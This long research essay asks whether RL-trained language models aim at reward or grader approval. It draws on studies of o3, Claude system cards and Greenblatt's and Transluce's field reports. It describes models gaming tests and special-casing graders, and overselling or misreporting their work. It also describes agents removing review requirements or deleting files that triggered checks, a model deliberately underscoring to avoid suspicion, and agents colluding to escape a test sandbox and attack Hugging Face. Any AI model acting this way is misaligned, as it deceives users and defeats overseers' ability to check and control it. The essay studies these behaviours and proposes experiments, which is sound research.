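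In other cases, the model's actions did reflect its reasoning. Over the run, the model searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed existed. Højmark and colleagues describe a checkpoint that found a hidden grading script, saw that the script checked for a certain string-parsing pattern, and added that pattern to unrelated code. In their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have come without any written reasoning about graders.

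### What a sentence about reward can mean

In one transcript from the survey scenario, the late checkpoint wrote that it had to decide what to tell the board "to maximize final reward", and added, "we only care about grade for this conversation". Read literally, this is a plan with reward as its goal, which is close to the strong claim.

But as Turner warned, a model that writes about reward may be using the word for another goal. This model also wrote that it wanted to "pass (complete tasks)", so it may have learned to call finishing the task "reward". Or the sentence may have played no part in how it chose its answer.

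The model's vocabulary makes its reasoning harder to interpret. As training went on, it increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for things outside the scenario that might be judging it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only through extensive manual review. The model also mentioned "Redwood", apparently after Redwood Research, more often than OpenAI, and used the name loosely for things to do with deception, testing or alignment. It may likewise not use "reward" in the textbook sense.

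Schoen and Nitishinskaya conclude that the transcripts don't directly reveal why the model took misaligned actions. Intervening on the reasoning gives better evidence than reading it. In earlier work, Schoen and colleagues found that the released o3's remarks about seeming to be in an alignment test causally affected how often it misbehaved.

### What remained after later training

o3 went through further training before its release, including training for alignment. The share of samples with metagaming changed very differently from one test to another:

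| Test | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| High score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the log test, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% as metagaming also fell. The model may have started reporting honestly for good reasons, or it may have kept thinking about its graders without writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the last test, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

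Alignment training could leave this reasoning about graders in place even when it removes bad behaviour. Suppose a model lies in a training scenario because it expects the grader to reward finished tasks, and it gets a low score. It can score higher next time by caring about honesty, or just by concluding that graders in such scenarios reward honesty. The second change may be smaller for a model that already works out what its graders reward.

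Metagaming was rare in deployment. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These figures cover only written reasoning that the monitor flagged.

### Signs of grader awareness in activations

Anthropic has looked for reasoning about graders that a model doesn't write down. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first describes the reasoning the model did write during training. In about 0.1% of training episodes, this included speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. In one episode, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. Instead of asking the user about the date, the model considered whether the clock on its grader's computer might show an earlier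 one. The clearest cases came early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear instances of such overt reasoning in the final model.

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations at one point in a text into a short description in words. The researchers decoded activations at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of episodes from across reinforcement learning. A classifier based on Claude then judged whether any of the descriptions reflected reasoning about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs of such reasoning even though the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. A second classifier, which looked for cases where the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, flagged 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading.

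The 5% figure is very uncertain. If signs of a grader are present at a fraction f of the points in an episode, the chance that 50 random samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰

When f is 1%, this chance is about 39%, so the method would miss most such episodes, and Anthropic thinks the true rate could be higher than 5%. But by the same formula, if the method wrongly detected a grader in one description out of a thousand, it would flag about 4.9% of episodes even if the model never thought about graders. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the awareness is real, but it doesn't trust the method for precise rates.

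*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. This concern applies to a method in which one Claude model judges descriptions of another's activations.

Anthropic found no increase in bad behaviour accompanying Opus 4.8's attention to graders. The model misled users about its work less often than earlier models did. But when Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to review a draft of the system card, it pointed out that none of the evaluations specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 would game its training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements of this would be desirable.

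### More and less exploitable environments

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reported a more careful comparison. The researchers divided coding environments used in training into two groups, one with a higher risk that the model would exploit a language-model grader and one with a lower risk. They then applied the same decoding method to both groups and ran a second check on the flagged episodes. They used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and warn that the results could differ.

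Grader awareness was considerably more common in the high-risk environments. It appeared in about 24% of episodes there, including 6% in which the model seemed to be exploiting its grader, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). This exploitative awareness appeared almost only in the high-risk group. Comparing the two groups is more informative than the single rate for Opus 4.8, because a constant error rate would affect both groups equally.

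The researchers checked the result with probes, which measure how far a model's activity points in a chosen direction. They recorded the activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of versions which added, for instance, that the code was part of a training episode and that a grader would judge its style. Subtracting the first set of activations from the second gave a direction v associated with grading. For the activations a at each sampled point, the probe's reading was

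cos(a − ā, v)

where ā is the average activation and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A reading near 1 means that the activity points the same way as v, and a reading near 0 means that it is unrelated.

Probe readings were higher in the high-risk environments and, within those environments, also higher in the episodes that the decoding method had flagged. The first difference could have other causes, because the two groups of environments may differ in many ways besides how exploitable they are. But the agreement between the two methods within the high-risk group suggests that both were detecting something about grading. A third method, which breaks activations down into separate features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic suspects that the idea of a grader is too complex for the features available.

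Grader awareness also grew over training in the high-risk environments, though the passive kind, in which the model seems only to register that a grader exists, grew more than the exploitative kind. Later results show that awareness doesn't always grow. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model wrote about graders in most of its longer agentic coding episodes when reinforcement learning began, and that the rate stayed roughly flat afterwards. The count excluded prompts that mention a grader. Most of this awareness must have come from earlier stages of training, which fits the argument that a language model already has the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning can strengthen its use.

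Mythos 5.1 often mentioned graders during training, but these mentions rarely accompanied successful cheating. In a large family of coding environments, the model was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, a lower rate than for any earlier Claude model in the comparison. In a smaller set of environments, however, it tried to access answers or hidden tests in roughly a fifth of episodes.

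### Weakening the representation

Probes can show only that awareness and behaviour occur together. To test whether one affects the other, Anthropic used steering to suppress grading-related directions in every layer of Fable 5 while the model worked on tasks from high-risk environments. Anthropic kept the steering weak enough that output quality hardly suffered.

When the researchers suppressed internal directions that represent a grader, the model showed fewer of the presentation habits that graders seemed to encourage, such as announcing that it had followed the user's instructions. It also earned less reward for its behaviour. The reward fell most when they suppressed the most specific direction, which they had derived from a phrase about using a style that exploits a language-model judge. So the representation of a grader affects this model's behaviour and, in these environments, helps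 it get reward.

Steering changed how the model presented its solutions more than it changed their content, although Anthropic didn't measure other effects. Anthropic also rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became rarer and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Other features of the prompts must therefore trigger some of the same behaviour, as we would expect of learned habits.

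Anthropic says these experiments give no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit its tasks in general. To test this, Anthropic suggests strengthening the representation and checking whether the model hacks more.

Steering had less consistent effects on o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered the model along directions based on the difference between evaluation and deployment. Depending on the test, this made the model behave better or worse, and sometimes steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions. They concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't organised around that distinction, which suggests that a representation researchers can name and locate may not be the one the model is using.

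### What ranks the options

The steering results for Fable 5 could come from a model that doesn't plan for reward. Suppose G is 1 when the model represents a grader and 0 when it doesn't, and the log-odds that it announces its compliance are 2G − 1. It then makes the announcement in 73% of answers when G is 1, and in 27% when steering sets G to 0. If graders like the announcement, steering also lowers the average reward. The representation of the grader affects this model's behaviour, but the model never predicts a score or compares two answers.

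A model that fits the target view would do something closer to this:

choose the action a with the highest R̂(a)

where R̂(a) is the reward the model expects for that action. Steering against its awareness of grading might lower its reward too, since it would be worse at estimating R̂. The experiments therefore can't distinguish between the two models.

To confirm the target view directly, researchers would have to find R̂ inside the model. R̂ would have to take different values for different options before the model chose between them. Raising an option's value should make the model choose it, whether it is an honest repair, a special case or an edit to the score file. The values should also change when the model's beliefs about its grader change. The probes for Fable 5 measure whether the model's activity resembles its activity when a prompt mentions grading, not how well the model expects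 a particular piece of code to score.

Finding a quantity that predicts reward would not be enough to show that a model is aiming at reward. The CoinRun agent ran past the point where its critic predicted the most reward. A language model trained with PPO also has a critic (GRPO doesn't use one), so researchers could expect to find reward predictions there whatever the model's goal was.

A model's estimate of reward could also be hard to distinguish from its confidence that its answer is right, because the two rise and fall together when the grader judges correctly. When a test is faulty, the model should have high confidence in the correct date function but expect low reward for it, and the reverse for the function special-cased to pass the test. If the model chose the function with the higher expected reward in such cases, and editing that estimate changed its choice, this would be strong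 evidence that its search ranks actions by reward. If it chose the function it was more confident was correct, it would be aiming at correct work, even if it also kept track of its likely score.

Researchers located the Sokoban agent's plans and changed its moves by intervening on them, so this kind of evidence is possible for a small network. A large language model may make the comparison in its written reasoning, where it is easier to see. In one o3 transcript, the model was instructed not to write code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway to get accurate answers, but reasoned that whoever was monitoring it would see this, and decided to obey. It chose between two actions based on how an overseer would react, which resembles a ranking by R̂ more closely than anything the probes have shown.

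Even when a model explicitly compares its options, the basis for its choice may be unclear. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted reward might give up some of its score if it expected a penalty for getting caught, but so might a model that only wanted to avoid attention.

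## Whether the pursuit of reward extends to ordinary use

Most of the evidence that models plan around their graders comes from training runs and tests. People also use these models every day for work that nobody scores, and in that setting OpenAI rarely saw them reason about graders in writing. In the summer of 2026, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that models plan for reward when a task looks like something a grader will score, but that in ordinary use they keep only some habits left over from training.

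He began with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so much in METR's tests that METR could hardly measure its ability. If Sol treated every task that way, he reasoned, it would be nearly useless, because it would spend its time looking for answer keys that don't exist. Yet he used Sol almost every day to discuss software design and write code, and he couldn't recall it ever cheating. It left his tests alone so reliably that he often had to push it to delete old ones he no longer needed. The faults he noticed were smaller: Sol sometimes didn't mention flaws in its work that it had probably detected, and it gave too much attention to minor errors that are easy to check. This is one person's experience, though he says he often watches which tools the model uses and has other checks in place.

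### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

The behaviors nostalgebraist calls "reward-instilled reflexes" stay the same whatever the model learns during a conversation. In "flexible reward-pursuit", the model changes its behavior in response to evidence so that it still gets reward. A model can usually carry out a reflex without reasoning, while pursuing reward takes reasoning and often several steps.

His main example of a reflex is the writing style of Claude Fable 5, which has verbal tics that many users find annoying. He suspects that a language-model judge rewarded the tics in training, presumably because someone thought users would like them. If a user says the tics annoy them, Fable can agree and accurately explain why, but has great difficulty stopping. A model that was trying to please this user would change its style.

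He also imagines a model trained in test environments that all have the same security hole. It might learn to type the one command that exploits the hole, and then type it at the start of every session on a user's computer, where the command does nothing. Such a model could never break out of an unfamiliar system, as the agents in the July 2026 hacking incidents could, because those agents worked out why a method had failed and tried another.

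The example of Fable's style is less clear than it looks. A crude judge might reward the tics whatever the user thinks of them, and a model that wanted this judge's approval would also keep them after a complaint. To tell a reflex from a pursuit, the new evidence has to be about the thing the model may be pursuing:

| What the model learns | Reflex | Pursuit of the user's approval | Pursuit of a crude judge's approval |
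|---|---|---|---|
| This user dislikes the habit | Keeps it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| The judge dislikes the habit | Keeps it | Keeps it if the user likes it | Drops it |

When Højmark and colleagues varied what models believed about the grader, the models' Python style changed too. This suggests that, at least in coding tests, some of a model's style is not a fixed habit. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of OpenAI's metagaming study, raised this experiment with nostalgebraist, who replied that he already accepted that models adapt to what they believe their grader wants. He claims they do this only in some contexts.

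### Tasks that look graded

According to nostalgebraist, the context that matters is what he calls a graded episode, typically a self-contained task whose outcome someone could score, like a benchmark question or a training exercise. He thinks models can easily tell such tasks from real requests. He is confident that if his own messages were shuffled together with benchmark prompts, a person could separate them with almost no mistakes.

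He compares this to school and work. In high-school history, he noticed that the correct multiple-choice answer was usually the longest, and he sometimes guessed the longest one when he didn't know. He kept the skills he learned at school when he started working, but he doesn't look for a hidden marking scheme in his manager's requests. Similarly, he finds that Sol has become very good at software design, which he thinks is hard to train with automatic scoring, but that it doesn't behave there as it does in tests.

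Researchers often ask whether a model can tell that it is being evaluated. nostalgebraist thinks graded episodes are a more stable category than evaluations, because evaluators try to make their tests look like real use and change them when models recognize them. People who write training tasks have no reason to disguise them this way, since they want the model to understand what counts as success.

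His most direct evidence is an informal comparison. When he had a Claude model improve something and reported a numerical score after each attempt, it fixated on the number and found solutions that scored well but didn't serve his purpose. The score often came from another language model applying a rubric. When he instead gave Claude the rubric and asked it to use its own judgement about the kind of thing he wanted, the results were much closer to what he had in mind. He hasn't studied this systematically, and he presents the whole hypothesis as something researchers should test.

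*Chasing the Public Score*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, studies coding agents that a user repeatedly asks to raise their score on a file whose correct answers are in the agent's workspace. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answers within ten rounds. This fits the idea that a visible score leads agents to chase it even when the request comes from a user. But the user was asking for a higher number, so an agent that took the request too literally would also have exploited the answers.

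### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest of the July incidents began in ExploitGym, an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and Sol for roughly 5%.

METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood summarised the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. They had found a general way to produce the answers within hours. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look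 legitimate. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

This is much better evidence of planning around a grader than special-casing is. An agent that wanted only to find the answer could have stopped once it had it. These agents kept working because of a false belief about the scorer, so they weren't just repeating what had worked on it before.

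Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit a model that pursues reward for its own episode. The agents recruited volunteers to end their runs early so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Each volunteer gave up its own chance of a good score. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes learned in training to cooperate through improvised channels, probably because they had also practised with an official tool for working together. The volunteers may have acted on this learned tendency to cooperate.

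OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes training episodes that rewarded similar conduct. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent got into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. This kind of cheating and probing of systems outside the task both became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident.

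After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the software and system prompt that OpenAI's customers get could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This is the most controlled evidence that context matters, because the exercises came from the same test. However, the customer prompt encourages a model to stay within bounds. The model may have taken the situation for real use, as nostalgebraist proposes, but it may instead have followed the instruction or concluded that a grader would now penalise the attack.

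### Reports from long and difficult work

Other people have had much worse experiences in everyday use. Greenblatt described one in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult projects without supervision. The models stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated without making that clear. On certain kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

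In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. It described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it hadn't.

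Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking. He thinks most of it comes from a kludge and doubts that the models are deliberately pursuing a goal. His view of the mechanism is close to that of nostalgebraist, who classes the problems in Greenblatt's essay as reflexes because they continue even when the model can see that the user dislikes them.

Some of Greenblatt's details don't fit that description well. To stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early, he made it go through a checklist and output a sentence confirming that it had done so. The model skipped steps, cited time limits that didn't exist, listed unfinished work as a known limitation, and sometimes output the sentence when it wasn't true, so he had to close a number of loopholes. A model that finds a new excuse when the old one fails is adapting, which is how nostalgebraist defines pursuit. But the model admitted the truth as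 soon as someone asked, which it would not have done if it had been trying hard to appear successful. It may have been aiming only to quit, with no plan for what would happen if the user checked.

Schoen objected that nostalgebraist relied too heavily on his own experience. He said that models regularly hack in everyday coding, and nobody claims they do it all the time. He also doubted that Sol's skill in software design was evidence that abilities carry over without the bad behaviour, because developers probably train design skills directly, using language models to score the work against rubrics. In reply, nostalgebraist said that frequent cheating in other people's work was consistent with his argument, since he expected behaviour to depend on context. Schoen found this weaker claim more reasonable, but thought the original essay suggested a much stronger one.

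### Other explanations for the difference

Training tasks also tend to be long and unsupervised, whereas people often check everyday work every few minutes. One reader of nostalgebraist's essay thought this was the difference that mattered. He had told a coding agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and hours later found that it had disabled 15 as impossible and hard-coded the answers to ten more. Greenblatt also saw more cheating when agents put more work into a task. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had a larger budget for reasoning.

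A longer run could produce more cheating even if the model's inclination never changed. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of starting to cheat at each step, it will cheat in about 1% of ten-step conversations (1 − 0.999¹⁰) and about 63% of 1,000-step runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This large difference between contexts would be due only to the number of opportunities to cheat.

Difficulty matters too. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Thaman likewise found more cheating on harder versions of a task than on easier ones.

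This weakens the evidence from daily use. If Sol can do nearly everything nostalgebraist asks, it would have little reason to risk cheating on his tasks, even if reward were its goal in every context. But he also rarely if ever saw Sol waste effort trying to satisfy an imaginary grader. That is harder to explain this way, because a model with reward as its goal everywhere should sometimes do so.

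The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested the order of training might explain the difference. Developers could first use automatic scoring to teach a model difficult skills, then have experts compare its answers on realistic work and train it towards the answers the experts prefer. The second stage could keep the skills and remove the cheating, at least in situations like those the experts judged. Byrnes called this speculative, since outsiders don't know how companies train their models. He later said he should have described feedback from AI models instead of human experts.

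Another reader thought reinforcement learning had probably produced most of the helpful behaviour as well. If a training task begins in the middle of a realistic coding session, and the grader applies a complicated rubric, a model can't easily guess what will score well, so doing what the user wants may be the simplest way to get a high score. If this is right, a model could have the same aim in tests and in daily use, and behave differently because it expects different graders.

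If models pursued reward whenever a task looked graded, we might also expect them to attack the language-model judges that score their conversations. A third reader pointed out that nobody seems to have reported elaborate attempts to do this, although models do attack the systems around hacking tests. Perhaps a few stylistic flourishes already get a high score from the judges, and more effort would not raise it. In that case, models would learn to pursue reward flexibly only on tasks where flexible methods had increased their reward, and would not do so just because a task looked graded.

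### What happens in real coding sessions

Personal reports can't show how common these problems are. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined about 8,600 real sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. A language model judged each session for two behaviours that Greenblatt's essay had suggested. An agent oversells if it describes its work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, when it could easily have described it accurately. It evades monitoring if it weakens a test or a review process without permission.

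| Sessions | Behaviour | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe cases were either blatant or had serious consequences. In one, changes to the main copy of a project's code needed a reviewer's approval. The agent removed the requirement, added its own unreviewed changes, and then put the requirement back.

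The figures help explain why experienced users disagree. Someone with 200 sessions would have about an 82% chance of never seeing a severe case of overselling at the rate in Transluce's own sessions, but under a 3% chance at the SWE-chat rate. The two groups differed in their tasks, and perhaps in their models and working habits, so the data don't show which of these caused the difference in rates. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break.

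Opus 4.6 produced more than three-quarters of the SWE-chat sessions, so the results support Greenblatt's account of that model more than they test what nostalgebraist observed in Sol and Fable.

They do count against his claim that the bad effects of reinforcement learning in routine use are almost all reflexes. In one session, an agent was supposed to coordinate other agents and leave the coding to them. When it tried to write code itself, an automatic check blocked it, and the agent deleted the file that triggered the check. In another, an agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a certain procedure, then decided that the fix was too small to need it. These agents recognised a particular obstacle and found a way round it.

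In the reasoning that Transluce quotes, however, the agents wanted to finish quickly, thought the checks were unnecessary, and didn't mention a grader. They were flexibly pursuing a finished task, which supports the weak form of the target view but isn't evidence that agents pursue reward itself in ordinary sessions.

### An aim that depends on context

Shard theory predicts this kind of dependence on context. But an influence that makes a model plan for its grader's approval during graded tasks also fits the target view. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were planning for a scorer's verdict, whatever they would have done in an ordinary conversation. The evidence from daily use counts against a version of the target view in which models pursue reward above all else in every context and seek out opportunities to get it.

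Two structures could produce this pattern. In the first, cues in the prompt, such as a visible score, trigger the pursuit of reward much as they would trigger a habit. In the second, reward is the model's goal in every context, but the model acts on it only when it considers a grader likely enough to be present. Suppose that cheating gains the model 1 unit of reward if someone is grading, and that effort and risk always subtract 0.2 units. The model then cheats when it puts the probability of a grader above 0.2. If it puts that probability at 0.9 in a hacking test and at 0.01 when a user asks for advice, it would cheat only in the test, just as a model that responds to cues would.

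The boundary between graded tasks and ordinary use may also shift. Many users already give coding agents a goal and a measurable score and leave them to run in a loop, which makes everyday work look more like training. Redwood Research's essay adds that companies will probably train models on real usage, partly to fix the faults Greenblatt describes. Some ordinary sessions would then have a grader. A model that pursued reward everywhere would have reason to expect one, and a model that responds to cues could learn to treat signs of ordinary use as signs of grading. In both cases, the model's treatment of its users would depend more on how easily it could fool the graders.

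## Experiments that would separate the two views

Psychologists have long had to tell goals from habits in animals, which can't explain why they act. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food or because pressing has become automatic, and its behavior is the same in both cases as long as the food is worth having. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, told the two apart by changing the food's value to the rats. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had worked for and others to dislike the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the rats learned the dislike from an injection that made them ill after eating.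 When they could press the lever again, the rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the other rats.

The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats couldn't learn on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Rats that pressed less must have remembered what pressing led to and stopped wanting it. A rat that keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat is acting from habit. Some training methods produce this result after about 360 rewarded presses, according to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021).

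*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) adapts this procedure, outcome devaluation, to AI agents. Researchers would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length. They would then make the rewarded outcome worthless, either by telling the agent or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it, and test both copies without feedback. Setting the reward to zero would often fail with a policy-gradient algorithm, because a language model learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward. Researchers would instead have to tell the model or change its beliefs with invented documents.

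A model might also persist because it doesn't know what its actions lead to. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, but also knew less about which response produced which outcome. So if a coding agent keeps writing special cases after it learns that the tests now check hidden dates, researchers should ask it whether special cases would pass.

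### What each aim predicts

A model's planning might aim at the reward signal, the number that training uses, or at the grader's approval, a favourable judgement of its work regardless of that number. It might instead aim at the task outcome, such as passing tests, or the model might have no aim beyond its habits. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, doesn't count aiming at the task outcome as optimising for reward.

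| Intervention | Aim: reward signal | Aim: grader's approval | Aim: task outcome | Habits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference changes | Follows the new preference | Follows the new preference | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Grading is credibly absent | Stops working for a score | Stops working for approval | Carries on as before | Carries on if the usual cues are there |
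| Reward is available without the task | Takes the reward and skips the task | Takes it only if the grader would approve | Does the task | Does the task, unless training reinforced taking such rewards |
| Doing the task brings no reward | Skips the task if something else pays | Does it only if the grader would approve | Does the task | Does it if the usual cues are there |
| A habit stops paying | Drops the habit | Drops it if the grader no longer approves | Drops it only if it no longer helps the task | Keeps the habit |
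| Researchers suppress the model's representation of the grader | Scores worse where grader and task differ | Pleases the grader less where grader and task differ | Changes little | Changes little, unless the representation triggers the habit |

No single row separates all four hypotheses. Changing the grader's preference can't distinguish a model whose goal is a high score from one whose goal is the grader's approval. Offering the model a way to get reward without doing the task can distinguish them, provided that the grader would object. A model that aims at the task outcome and one that follows a set of habits will mostly behave the same way until a habit stops helping with the task.

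### Which rows have results

Researchers have most thoroughly tested how models respond when the grader's preference changes. The promise test with o3's late checkpoint is evidence against explaining the model's behavior by habits alone or by an aim at the task outcome alone. However, Højmark and colleagues' documents changed which action would win approval without reducing the value of approval, so the test was not strictly a devaluation. An experiment closer to the one with rats would convince a model that its scores were going to be thrown away.

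The evidence on how models behave without grading comes mostly from everyday use, where the tasks also differ from training in many other ways. The same document method could give a cleaner result by teaching one copy of a model that a certain kind of session is always scored and another copy that it never is, then giving both copies identical tasks.

Offering reward without the task also has a counterpart in animal research, called contingency degradation. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how an animal presses a lever less once it starts to receive the food whether or not it presses. Researchers could tell a coding agent that every submission will get full marks. The nearest existing result comes from Anthropic, which tried to lead Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models in other experiments learned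 to change a score they had access to, but training had rewarded them for it. A better test would make the agent choose between finishing the task and raising its score, because an agent that can do both doesn't show which it prefers.

An agent that ignores free reward may have failed to find it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than a missing goal, so it starts with standard capability tests.

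The only result on tasks that bring no reward is partial. In the promise test, the late o3 checkpoint was willing to give up its task for approval, but the experiment didn't test whether it would do an unrewarded task when another activity was rewarded.

The row for cases in which a habit is no longer rewarded is closest to the original rat experiment, and it is nearly empty. The METR figures that Rogero reproduces don't belong there. Agents went on hacking after a request not to cheat, but the request changed what the user wanted without changing the agent's expected score. Claude Fable 5's verbal tics, which persist despite users' complaints, would make a better test. Researchers could change what Fable believes about the judge that presumably rewarded the tics and see whether the tics stop.

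If the tics continued, that wouldn't prove they were habits. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that no established test positively identifies a habit. If a response continues after its reward is devalued, this rules out that reward as the goal but doesn't show that a cue controls the response. They therefore trained rats to earn the same food by making a different response to each of two signals. The rats kept responding after the food lost its value, and each signal still brought out its own response. Evidence that each of Fable's tics follows a particular cue would similarly strengthen the case for habit.

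Anthropic's steering experiments with Fable 5 partly fill the last row, but they can't rule out a habit triggered by the representation of a grader. Schulz and Scheuber would instead silence the pathway that leads directly from a cue to a response. If the agent then started to respond to the value of the outcome, a habit must have been overriding its goal. They consider this the most informative part of their design because the agent's input stays the same and so can't explain the change. The test works only if researchers can separate the habit from the planning inside the network, which may be very hard in a large language model.

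### Turner's forecasts

In December 2025 Turner turned his view into two forecasts that a published result could refute. He predicts that no one will train a system by reinforcement learning and have it spontaneously become a reward optimiser. He would accept a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication as proof that he was wrong, if it described a system that met three conditions:

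- Given a clear choice between more reward without the finished task and the finished task without more reward, it takes the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told the system to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task doesn't count.

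Existing results don't meet the first condition, which requires a choice that combines two rows of the table. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of runs when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so it gave up the task for approval more often than Turner's threshold requires. But this was only one kind of task, and the model didn't try to alter its score. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to trick or tamper with a scorer, but they saw this as a way to pass their test, so they never had to choose between tampering and passing. Another model tampered with its reward after training on environments its developers knew were hackable, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such training is standard.

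The condition about influencing the signal makes the forecast harder to refute. A model that always abandoned unscored work for scored work, but never tampered with its score, might fit Turner's own definition of a reward optimiser without refuting the forecast.

His other forecast is about where the behaviour comes from. To refute it, a result would have to meet all three conditions above and also show that the model wasn't copying stories about misbehaving AIs. Researchers could show this by repeating the result with a model whose pretraining contained no text about AI. They could also use a method already shown to be reliable to remove the stereotype of the misbehaving AI and find that the behaviour persists, or present a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

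Schulz and Scheuber suggest a check, which they call a told copy, that takes fewer resources. Researchers take the model as it was before reinforcement learning and describe the training history to it. If this copy takes the free reward, researchers can't tell the effect of the training from the effect of a description. If it doesn't, and it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then the training added something that the description didn't. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies, including Anthropic's experiment on reward tampering, and found that none included this check.

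Telling an untrained copy about its situation doesn't rule out that the trained model is playing a character learned from text, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a character without teaching the model anything new about its situation. Schulz and Scheuber mention a reasoning model that was rewarded for incorrect advice and then more often named DAN, a character people invented to make chatbots drop their safety rules, in its reasoning. To test for this, researchers could tell an untrained copy to play the character, or remove the internal feature that corresponds to the character from the trained model. They could exclude such characters by using reinforcement learning on a model that had never seen language, but that model would also have no concept of a grader, so researchers could conclude little from a negative result about models that do.

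### Training a reward optimiser on purpose

Turner's method for building a reward optimiser on purpose is to instruct a model to maximise reward, then train it on its answers with the instruction removed. A model built this way couldn't count as evidence against his forecasts, because its aim would come from the instruction.

A model built to pursue reward could serve as a positive control, a case in which the experimenters already know what the test should find. Suppose this model takes free reward in 95% of runs and an ordinary model does so in 5%. The test can then detect the aim, and the ordinary model probably lacks it in that setting. If the built optimiser takes the reward in only 10% of runs, the ordinary model's 5% is very weak evidence that it lacks the aim. The opportunity may be too hard to find, or the training may not have produced the intended aim.

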